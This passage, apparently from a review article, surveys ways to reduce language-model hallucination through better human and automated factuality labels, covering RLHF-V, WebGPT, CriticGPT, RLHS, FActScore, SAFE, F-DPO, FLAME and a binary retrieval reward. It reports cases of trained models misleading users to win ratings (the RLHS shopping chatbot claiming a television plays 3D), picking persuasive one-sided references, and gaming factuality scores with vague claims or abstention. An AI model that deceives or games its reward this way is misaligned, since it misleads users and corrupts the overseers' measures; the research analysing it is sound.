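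The reward also encourages the model to copy from the passages. On factuality alone, a sentence adds 0.5 if it passes, subtracts 0.5 if it fails and adds nothing if it is left out. This is the scoring rule with a penalty of 1, so the model gains on average from any sentence that is more likely than not to pass. Copied sentences are a safe choice, as the factuality model's mistakes were often on sentences that rephrased a passage. When the researchers lowered the weight on relevance, answers grew longer, took more from the passages and scored higher on factuality. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models had learned to copy for a similar reason.

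Marking one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. Two annotators agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, though annotators also agree when both miss an error. The researchers used a qualifying test to choose their 15 annotators from about 70 applicants, and showed them a human-written reference answer. The researchers consider the reference answer unnecessary in practice, but the passages are harder to do without because annotators used them to decide which facts to mark.

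### Correcting the error

Annotators can also correct the errors they find. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct a model's descriptions of images, a task where the evidence is always on the screen. Annotators rewrote only the wrong parts of each description. The corrected version then became the preferred answer, and the original became the rejected one. The descriptions averaged 64 words and between two and three corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

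The two versions share nearly all their wording, so length, tone and style can have little influence on the label. If the annotator misses an error, it appears in both versions and roughly cancels out, whereas in an ordinary comparison the label can reward it.

Yu and colleagues trained on about 1,400 of these pairs with a version of DPO that gives corrected words more weight. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Theirs uses

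$$\frac{1}{|u|+\gamma|c|}\Big(\sum_{t\in u}\log p_t+\gamma\sum_{t\in c}\log p_t\Big),$$

where $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $c$ the set of corrected ones, $p_t$ the probability the model gives token $t$, and $\gamma$ is 5. People then marked the errors in each model's responses to 146 requests.

| Model | Responses with any error | Responses with an object error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.7% | 33.6% |
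| Fine-tuned on image questions with human answers | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| Also trained on corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% |
| Also trained on corrections, weighted DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that 1,400 samples cut the hallucination rate by 34.8%, but that figure is the relative fall in object errors alone. Responses with an error of any kind fell by about 26%, and half of that reduction came from fine-tuning on image questions, before the model was trained on any corrections. The corrections do seem to account for the whole drop in object errors. Giving extra weight to the corrected words made a difference of about three responses in 146, too few to show that it helps.

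Corrections may need fewer examples than rankings. After training on 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as it did after training on 2,200 ranked pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. The comparison is imperfect because the ranked pairs were collected for a different model, and models tend to learn more from labels on their own answers.

Keeping most of the model's own wording also reduces the risk of training it to state details it cannot make out in the image. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger OpenAI model, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its responses with an error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They connect this to Schulman's warning about imitating a more capable source. Corrections still carry some of this risk, since an annotator may add a detail that the model cannot see.

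More than half of the corrected model's responses still contained an error. Annotators can only correct errors they notice, and Pang and colleagues' volunteers often missed errors in images they were looking at, although they had just 20 seconds for each. Facts that are not on the screen are also harder to correct. To correct the Murakami answer, an annotator would have to know or look up Jon Fosse's name.

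### Evidence beside the answer

One way to make up for annotators' missing knowledge is to have the model supply the evidence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, save quotations from the pages it visited and write an answer that cited them. Annotators then compared two answers, each with its own references.

The researchers asked annotators whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They did not ask annotators to research whether the claim was true, which they considered too difficult and subjective. In the full procedure, annotators rated the trustworthiness of each source, marked how well the references supported each claim, did the same for the other answer, and then chose between the two. Unsupported information came first in the list of criteria. Annotators were therefore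 judging whether an answer was faithful to its references and how far to trust those references, rather than whether the answer was factual.

A comparison took about ten minutes, so the roughly 21,500 that the project collected took about 3,600 hours. The annotators were mostly graduates, paid by the hour after a trial period. They agreed with one another 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's annotators did. The tasks differ, but the references did not lead to an obvious increase in agreement on which answer was better.

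Annotators could skip most of these steps in 90% of the comparisons, and training used only their final choice. Nakano and colleagues tried having the reward model also predict some of the other ratings, but this did not make it significantly more accurate. When Singhal and colleagues later trained a reward model on the published comparisons, it learned little besides length. Giving annotators better evidence doesn't guarantee a better reward if the label records only one choice.

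WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It beat GPT-3 on both measures, but it could search the web and GPT-3 could not, so the labels may explain only part of the difference. Labels did improve the answers in general, since people preferred the best of 64 answers, as chosen by the reward model, to a single answer from the SFT model 68% of the time. That comparison measured overall preference. The researchers did not directly test whether the model hallucinated less, because annotators found subtle hallucinations hard to spot even with the references in front of them. The remaining errors typically arose when the model paraphrased a source or combined several.

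#### Why a supported answer can be wrong

An accurate quotation can come from an unreliable page. WebGPT was asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, and it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". An annotator who checks only whether the source contains the claim would approve this answer. Under the instructions, annotators therefore also had to judge whether the source was trustworthy, but to do that they still needed to know which sites to trust on an unfamiliar subject.

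A quotation can also be reliable and still give a one-sided picture, and an annotator who sees only the quotations the model chose cannot tell what it left out. Nakano and colleagues write that their procedure rewards models for picking references that annotators will find convincing, whether or not those references represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's habit of accepting the assumptions in a question, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

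DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* in 2022, used a similar method but could also decline to answer. People rated its answers high quality 80% of the time on a set of factual search questions and 67% on questions that needed longer explanations. When it declined the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. The developers also tested it on TruthfulQA and concluded, as Nakano and colleagues had, that evidence can support a false claim.

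Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's references make it look more authoritative, so people may rely on it too much. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators did let errors pass when the citations looked convincing but weren't.

### Help from another model

Nakano and colleagues suggest exposing selective evidence by training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, as in a proposed method called debate. A simpler method is critique, in which a model points out possible errors and a person decides whether they are real.

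In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws they left out of their critiques, so an annotator can't assume that a short critique covers every flaw.

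McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their model, CriticGPT, caught more bugs than the contractors paid to review the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless. Most of that data was not code, so critics may also help with other kinds of mistakes.

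CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. A person working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. The person therefore helped mainly by filtering out false alarms. This is easier for code, where a reviewer can run a test, than for a claim about an obscure novelist.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sentences are false, and a critic flags 80% of the false sentences and 10% of the true ones. It then flags 40 false sentences and 95 true ones, so about 70% of its warnings are mistaken. Annotators who trust every warning will penalise many true statements, and those who get used to dismissing warnings will start to miss real errors again.

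People do not always notice when a model's help is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Si and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanation of why each claim was true or false. Those who read explanations worked faster than those who used search and were about as accurate overall, but they trusted the explanations too much when these were wrong. Showing the case for both sides reduced this overreliance, but neither this nor adding explanations to the search results made people significantly more accurate than search alone.

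This experiment differs from CriticGPT's in what the person can do with the help. A critique points the reviewer to a particular line, which they can then inspect. An explanation of a factual claim often supplies facts the reader doesn't know, and a reader who can't check them must again judge how convincing they sound.

### Asking specialists

Hiring people who know the subject addresses missing knowledge more directly, but it relies on specialists giving similar labels. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric of eight safety and quality factors to rate 360 answers from four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models were answering messages written to resemble those of people in distress.

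The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters give the same answer similar scores and near 0 when the score depends mostly on who gave it. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most harm, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. On one factor, they agreed less than they would have by chance.

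Some of the disagreement arose because some psychiatrists rated more strictly than others, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Asking raters to compare answers would remove a constant gap, because a rater who scores everything lower still ranks the answers in the same order. But in interviews the psychiatrists also described different ideas of what a good answer should do. One approach put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that may match nobody's considered view, and they recommend training methods that preserve the disagreement.

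A study of three psychiatrists can show that specialists sometimes disagree this much, but not how often. It is also weak evidence about factual errors, because its rubric covered safety and quality. The same three people might well agree on the maximum dose of a drug. Specialist labels should therefore help most with claims that have a settled answer, and developers would do better to ask about those claims separately than to ask which whole response is best. If specialists only choose the best response, their disagreement about how directive an answer should be can hide that they all noticed the same false statement.

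### Judging after the consequences

Some false statements become obvious once a person acts on them, like the claims in Williams and colleagues' simulation that a restaurant booking had succeeded. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so it uses simulated ones.

Their main test is a shopping chatbot that has access to the features of three products. The customer has to ask about them, has one essential requirement, and usually wants the lowest price. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation when it ends. In RLHS, the customer rates it after deciding what to buy and learning whether that product meets the requirement. Utility measures how well the customer did. It is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the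 lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and supplied all the training labels. Models trained on immediate ratings learned to please these customers and mislead them. In one case, a customer wanted a television that could play 3D films. The product data did not specify whether the cheapest of the three televisions could, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that it could, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on delayed ratings said that the data did not specify this and recommended another television.

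With Llama 2 7B and PPO, training on immediate ratings produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Training on delayed ratings produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average utility, 0.18. The customers were simulated and may be easier to fool than real ones.

Liang and colleagues therefore also had 200 people each shop using one of two trained versions of Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

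| | Immediate ratings in training | Delayed ratings in training |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product. Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was far more likely to mislead them, so preference labels collected then would hardly have distinguished between the two. This is good evidence that the timing of labels matters, at least when the facts are hidden from the user and the consequences are clear.

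The benefit may extend beyond shopping. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on a group of hallucination tests was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on delayed ones. The shopping conversations were the only training data. But some of these tests measure whether a model can recognise hallucinations, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it produces fewer.

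An outcome can only expose an error that affects it. In a case the researchers present as a failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both had them, but the chatbot trained with delayed ratings said that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable and never learned about the cheaper one. The purchase had a utility of 0.81, and the customer had no reason to complain. A version of the method that reveals every product's features would expose the omission, but most real outcomes reveal less. For example, someone who repeats the wrong Nobel laureate's name may never find out that it was wrong.

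### What each method costs and which errors it addresses

| Method | Time or cost | Reason for missed errors it addresses | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans | 6 minutes per answer | One overall impression covers every fault | Those the supplied passages can't settle |
| Corrections | 1,400 corrected descriptions | Length and style sway the choice | Those the annotator doesn't see |
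| References | 10 minutes per comparison | Missing knowledge, time needed to search | Selective or unreliable sources |
| Model critiques | Training a critic and checking its warnings | Lack of time and attention | Those the critic misses or explains away |
| Specialists | Scarce, expensive people | Missing knowledge | Those on which specialists differ |
| Delayed ratings | Simulating outcomes | Persuasive claims the user can't yet check | Those without visible consequences |

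The careful methods are slow. One WebGPT comparison took at least 120 times as long as a comparison of video clips by Christiano and colleagues' contractors, which took three to five seconds. A developer could collect far more quick labels for the same money, but these would not average out errors that nearly everyone misses. The slower methods are more useful for those errors. In the earlier scoring formula, $d$ is the share of falsehoods annotators catch. Raising it from the 21% estimated for Hosking and colleagues' crowd to 50% would lower the penalty at which abstaining becomes the better choice from about 3.7 to 1.

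Annotators could also combine these methods by marking unsupported sentences with the help of references and a critic's warnings, then passing unresolved claims to a specialist. How much each step would raise $d$ is mostly unknown. Wu and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues measured how often their annotators agreed, and Yu and colleagues counted the errors left in the trained model's answers, but neither measure gives the share of false statements that annotators caught. The critique experiments come closer because they included flaws that people had inserted on purpose, so the researchers knew what there was to find.

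## What changes when a factual check replaces the annotator's judgement?

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had other models check the facts, to avoid the cost of human fact-checking, and kept the rest of preference training as it was. According to figures they cite, a professional takes about nine minutes to check one short biography written by a model, and checking 505 of them costs about $2,000.

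Replacing people with models changes which errors the training signal misses. When an automated checker judges one claim at a time, the overall impression of the answer can't bias its verdict. However, the checker can misinterpret its source, and the source may not cover the claim.

### From a biography to a preference pair

Tian and colleagues first had Llama 1 7B, a small Meta model, write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, such as Mary Wollstonecraft. GPT-3.5 then split each biography into separate claims. In the paper's example, a biography describes Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist born in Paris in 1951. He is a cellist born in Paris in 1955, so only the claim about his birthplace is true.

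A second copy of Llama 1 7B, fine-tuned for fact-checking, compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia article. A biography's score was the share of its claims that the article supported. If Wikipedia supported nine of twelve claims in one biography and six of twelve in another, the first became the preferred answer. Ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, so there were up to 13,320 pairs for the 296 people before the researchers dropped ties. They then used DPO to train the model on the remaining pairs, as if people had labelled them.

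A second version used no source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. This method uses the model's confidence as a stand-in for truth, so any falsehood the model repeats consistently scores high. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often repeat their confident errors, which is a reason to sample from a pretrained model, as Tian and colleagues did.

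The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, on biographies and on questions about medical conditions. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's own version, trained on human preference labels.

| Model | Biographies, correct | Biographies, wrong | Medical, correct | Medical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| SFT, then Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
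| SFT, then model's own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, then Wikipedia check | 19.9 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

The paper's abstract reports error rates 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's for biographies and 40% lower for medical answers, but this compares a model trained for one narrow task with a general assistant. Applying the Wikipedia check to Llama 2 Chat itself is a fairer test of what the check adds to human labels. Doing so lowered the error rate by about 33% for biographies and 13% for medical answers.

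Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the preferred answers and to produce these counts, so the model could have learned to score well on FActScore without becoming more accurate. To check, they hired people through Prolific to count the facts and errors in answers from Llama 1, using an assigned Wikipedia article. For biographies, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% by the human count and from 67% to 92% by FActScore. For medical answers, it rose from 66% to 84% by the human count and from 53% to 81% by FActScore. The human count therefore confirmed that accuracy improved, but FActScore overstated the medical gain by about ten percentage points.

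### An automated checker and crowd annotators

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, compared an automated checker called SAFE with crowd annotators. SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into facts, search Google for evidence on each one, and decide whether the results support it. The crowd's labels came from the FActScore project, whose annotators had checked about 16,000 facts in biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE gave the same label as the crowd for 72% of the facts and cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the annotators.

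That left roughly 4,500 facts on which SAFE and the crowd disagreed. The researchers relabelled a random sample of 100 and sided with SAFE on 76, with the crowd on 19 and with neither on five. If SAFE and the crowd were right wherever they agreed, SAFE would be accurate on about 93% of all the facts and the crowd on about 77%.

The researchers who settled the disagreements had also built SAFE, and their method favoured it. They used Google Search, as SAFE did, whereas the crowd had worked only from Wikipedia. An annotator who marked a true fact as unsupported because it was missing from Wikipedia had followed the instructions but was still counted as wrong. Some of the crowd's 76 apparent mistakes may therefore reflect the difference between faithfulness to Wikipedia and factuality.

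Both accuracy figures are probably too high, because SAFE and the crowdworkers may have made the same mistake on some of the facts they agreed on. A false claim repeated on many websites could mislead both. The comparison is good evidence that a checker with a search engine can label individual facts at least as well as crowdworkers with an encyclopedia, at a twentieth of the cost. It did not include annotators who had the same search engine and enough time to use it.

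### Correcting the labels people have already given

A factual check can also correct existing preference labels instead of replacing them all. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, call their version F-DPO. They started with about 80,000 pairs of answers labelled by people and models, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, mark each answer as factual or hallucinated. They swapped the labels when the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual. In their example, annotators may prefer "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the plain answer "Canberra", and the swap makes "Canberra" the preferred answer.

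They also made the training loss stricter for pairs in which only the preferred answer is factual. In the notation used earlier for DPO, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big),$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 for those pairs and 0 for all others, and $\lambda$ is 100 in the main experiments. When both answers are factual or both are hallucinated, this is ordinary DPO and the original preference decides. In the other pairs, the gap between the two implied rewards has to exceed $\beta\lambda$ before the loss becomes small. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, for example, the required gap would be 10.

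Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, hallucinated in 42.4% of answers before training, 30.2% after ordinary DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. Most of the gain came from the stricter loss, which lowered the rate to 15.0% without flipping. Flipping with ordinary DPO lowered it only to 28.0%. F-DPO did not help every model. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, hallucinated in 9.8% of answers before training, 11.6% after F-DPO and 14.2% after ordinary DPO.

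GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, with no source to consult in either role. When labelling, it had to mark an answer as hallucinated if it contained any unsupported or vague statement. But when scoring, it was told not to be a harsh critic, and an answer counted as hallucinated only if it scored below 5 out of 10. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human scores on a sample of answers.

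The scores also reflect more than factuality. One test prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. GPT-4o mini gave a refusal 9 for factuality and gave an answer that went along with the request 1, on the grounds that the answer promoted illegal acts. Some of the measured fall in hallucination may therefore come from a rise in refusals.

The improvement on Qwen3-8B also did not carry over to AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general requests. There the hallucination rate rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO, or from about 14 answers to about 24. TruthfulQA provides better evidence for the method because it uses an answer key. On that test, Qwen2.5-14B chose the correct option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

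F-DPO's stricter loss may make the model more confident in its errors, which these tests would not detect because Chaduvula and colleagues did not measure calibration. Huang and colleagues reduced confident errors by capping the gap between the two answers' implied rewards, whereas F-DPO widens it. This should do little harm when the factuality labels are right, but when GPT-4o mini marks a falsehood as true, the loss pushes the model unusually strongly toward that falsehood.

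### Factuality as one goal among several

An assistant also has to write stories and give advice, for which a factual check makes little sense. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues therefore used Llama 2 70B to sort requests into those that need facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. They applied the factual check only to the first group.

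Their first experiment, on a smaller Llama 2 model and biographies alone, shows that the source of the preferred answers matters. In each pair, the preferred biography came from a model that could look things up, and the rejected one came from the same model without that help. In the preferred biographies, 55% of claims were correct, compared with 39% in the rejected ones. Yet DPO on these pairs lowered the trained model's accuracy from 35.7% to 23.5%. When both biographies in each pair came from the model itself, and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred, DPO raised accuracy from 37.9% to 41.6%.

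This result supports Gekhman and colleagues' suggestion that unfamiliar facts in the preferred answers can do harm in DPO too.

During SFT in the full method, Lin and colleagues trained the model on its own answers to factual requests and on human answers to the rest. They then built two sets of preference pairs. For the first, the model judged which answer followed the instructions better. For the second, a separate checker split four answers to a factual request into claims, checked the claims against retrieved documents, and picked the most and least accurate answers. The researchers discarded a pair if its answers differed too much in how well they followed instructions. People wrote example answers for this training but supplied no preference labels.

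| Llama 2 70B, biographies | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Accuracy (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| FLAME's SFT | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

FLAME produced fewer wrong claims and more correct ones than standard training. Its answers also won 51.2% of comparisons with the standard model's on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, so by that measure the extra accuracy did not make it less helpful. But wrong claims still rose during FLAME's preference stage, from 19.5 to 28.5 per biography, because the preference pairs that were not about factuality rewarded longer and more detailed answers. Using only the factual pairs after standard SFT reduced wrong claims from 26.8 to 23.9, but the model lost 59.2% of its comparisons with the standard one.

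None of these versions was as accurate as the pretrained model, which reached 53.1% when given a few example biographies in the prompt. Its biographies averaged 15.3 correct and 13.5 wrong claims, and they were the least detailed.

### One point or none

The factual scores above are fractions, so a model can raise its score without becoming more useful, for example by adding safe but empty claims. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. Suppose nine of an answer's twelve claims are true, for a score of 75%. Adding another claim with a 70% chance of being true lowers the expected score slightly, to 74.6%, although the reader would probably learn something from it.

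*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained on VeriScore, a checker that scores the share of claims the evidence supports, the model drifted toward general statements and true remarks that had little to do with the question. The paper proposes an alternative, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, which gives an answer 1 if the checker finds no error and 0 if it finds any.

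For each training prompt, taken from real conversations with chatbots, the researchers collected up to ten web pages in advance. The model writes eight answers to the prompt. For each answer, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from these pages, and Qwen3-32B, a larger model, reads them alongside the whole answer and looks for contradictions. A reinforcement-learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then turns each reward $r_i$ into a training signal:

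$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

If two of the eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer then gets a normalized reward of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6, so training makes passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the reward doesn't change the model.

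The researchers compared this with several other ways of training the same model. The first two columns of figures are averages over two tests each.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Reward for overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
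| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

VeriScore chose the training answers for both SFT and DPO from a set the original model had written before training, so those rows don't test human labels. Both methods also differ from the binary reward in how they collect answers as well as how they score them. The VeriScore reward is a closer comparison because, like the binary reward, it scored new answers during training. It achieved most of the binary reward's reduction in hallucination on long answers, so the gain there seems to come mainly from checking the model's current answers. On short answers, the binary reward did much better. However, the VeriScore run was only about half as long, because the researchers stopped it early to limit damage to the model's other abilities.

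The reward for overall quality is the closest to an ordinary preference label, though a language model assigned it. Training with it raised the share of wrong claims in long answers. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the model's score for it by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

### Shorter answers and abstention

The binary reward favors shorter answers even more strongly, since each added claim can only raise the risk of scoring 0. If every claim is independently 95% likely to be true, an answer with 30 claims has a 21% chance of having no errors, and one with 14 has a 49% chance.

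After training with the binary reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so each biography had about 16 fewer wrong claims. This result depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a separate test with the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.001, one model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and tripling $\beta$ prevented this.

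A measure that looks only at accuracy would reward such brevity. Wei and colleagues therefore proposed one that also counts how much an answer says. If an answer has $S$ supported facts and $N$ unsupported ones, and a reader wants $K$ facts, then

$$P=\frac{S}{S+N},\qquad R=\min\!\Big(\frac{S}{K},1\Big),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An answer with a single true fact has perfect accuracy, but if the reader wants ten facts, it scores 0.18. With the same $K$ and the average claim counts above, the score of Chen and colleagues' model rises from 0.44 to 0.73.

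The binary reward also counts "I don't know" as a success, because an abstention contradicts nothing. In terms of the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues analysed, a correct answer and an abstention both score 1, and a wrong answer scores 0. A model could therefore get full marks by abstaining on every question, and only the drift penalty keeps it answering.

The original model rarely abstained on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's abstention and accuracy figures.

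| PopQA, Qwen3-8B | Wrong | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 20% | 8% |
| After the binary reward | 26.8% | 18% | 55% |

The model abstained on an additional 47% of questions, but its share of correct answers fell by only about 2 percentage points. It would have fallen by about 10 if the model had chosen those questions at random. Wrong answers fell by 44.4 percentage points, a relative drop of 62%. (The paper's abstract gives the drop as 44.4%.) When Chen and colleagues made the trained model answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its ability to answer correctly.

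Whether a 55% abstention rate is too high depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The trained model was right on 40% of the questions it answered. If a wrong answer did as much harm as a correct one did good, abstaining on every question would still have been better. But someone who can easily check a suggestion might prefer more guesses.

### What the checker misses

Every one of these methods depends on a checker, and the researchers usually measured success with a similar one.

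| Method | Who or what supplied the factual labels | Who or what scored the main results | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | A Llama model with Wikipedia, or the model's own confidence | FActScore | People counted errors in some answers |
| FLAME | A language model with retrieved documents | FActScore | No clear change on multiple-choice TruthfulQA |
| F-DPO | GPT-4o mini, without sources | GPT-4o mini | Better on multiple-choice TruthfulQA |
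| Binary reward | Qwen3-32B with web pages | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Fewer wrong answers on GPQA |

The binary reward cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 50.0% to 28.3%. Because GPQA has an answer key, a bias shared by two language models cannot explain that result.

A checker's false alarms also affect what a model learns. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently of one another. An entirely true answer with 30 claims would pass only 40% of the time, and one with 14 claims would pass 65% of the time. The model would learn to write less even when it made no mistakes. Attempts to make a checker more precise can make results worse. Lin and colleagues tried to exclude sentences that need no checking, such as "Of course", but the model that sorted the sentences made mistakes, and accuracy on biographies fell from 45.0%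 to 42.9%.

A factual check needs a rule for claims that no source covers, and the available rules err in opposite directions. FActScore counts an unsupported claim as wrong, so it penalises true claims that are missing from Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues' checker accepts any claim that its documents don't contradict, so an invented detail about an obscure person could pass because no web page mentions it. Tian and colleagues avoided much of the problem by choosing people and medical conditions with Wikipedia articles, but the topics on which a model is most likely to invent something tend to lack such articles.

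Measuring a checker's error rate still requires people. Their task is easier than ordinary preference labelling because they can judge a few hundred single claims against a source and take as long as they need. But Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most inconsistencies even with the source text on the screen, so agreement with hurried annotators is weak evidence that a checker is right.

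### Figures from current developers

Developers also report on hallucination in their newest models, but comparing two finished models cannot show which part of training caused the difference. Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Its results for Claude Mythos 5.1 are more mixed. On factual questions without access to sources, this model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. If that score is correct answers minus wrong ones, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right.

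OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same is true of hallucination tests. For example, F-DPO's results for Qwen3-8B were five times better on one set of requests and slightly worse on another.

Published hallucination rates can also measure different things. The newsletter karozieminski reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all of which have newer successors, on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Each rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, counted only among those it did not answer correctly. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly, 18% wrongly and abstains on 2% therefore has a hallucination rate of 90%. One that answers 30%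 correctly, 25% wrongly and abstains on 45% has a rate of 36%, although it gives more wrong answers.
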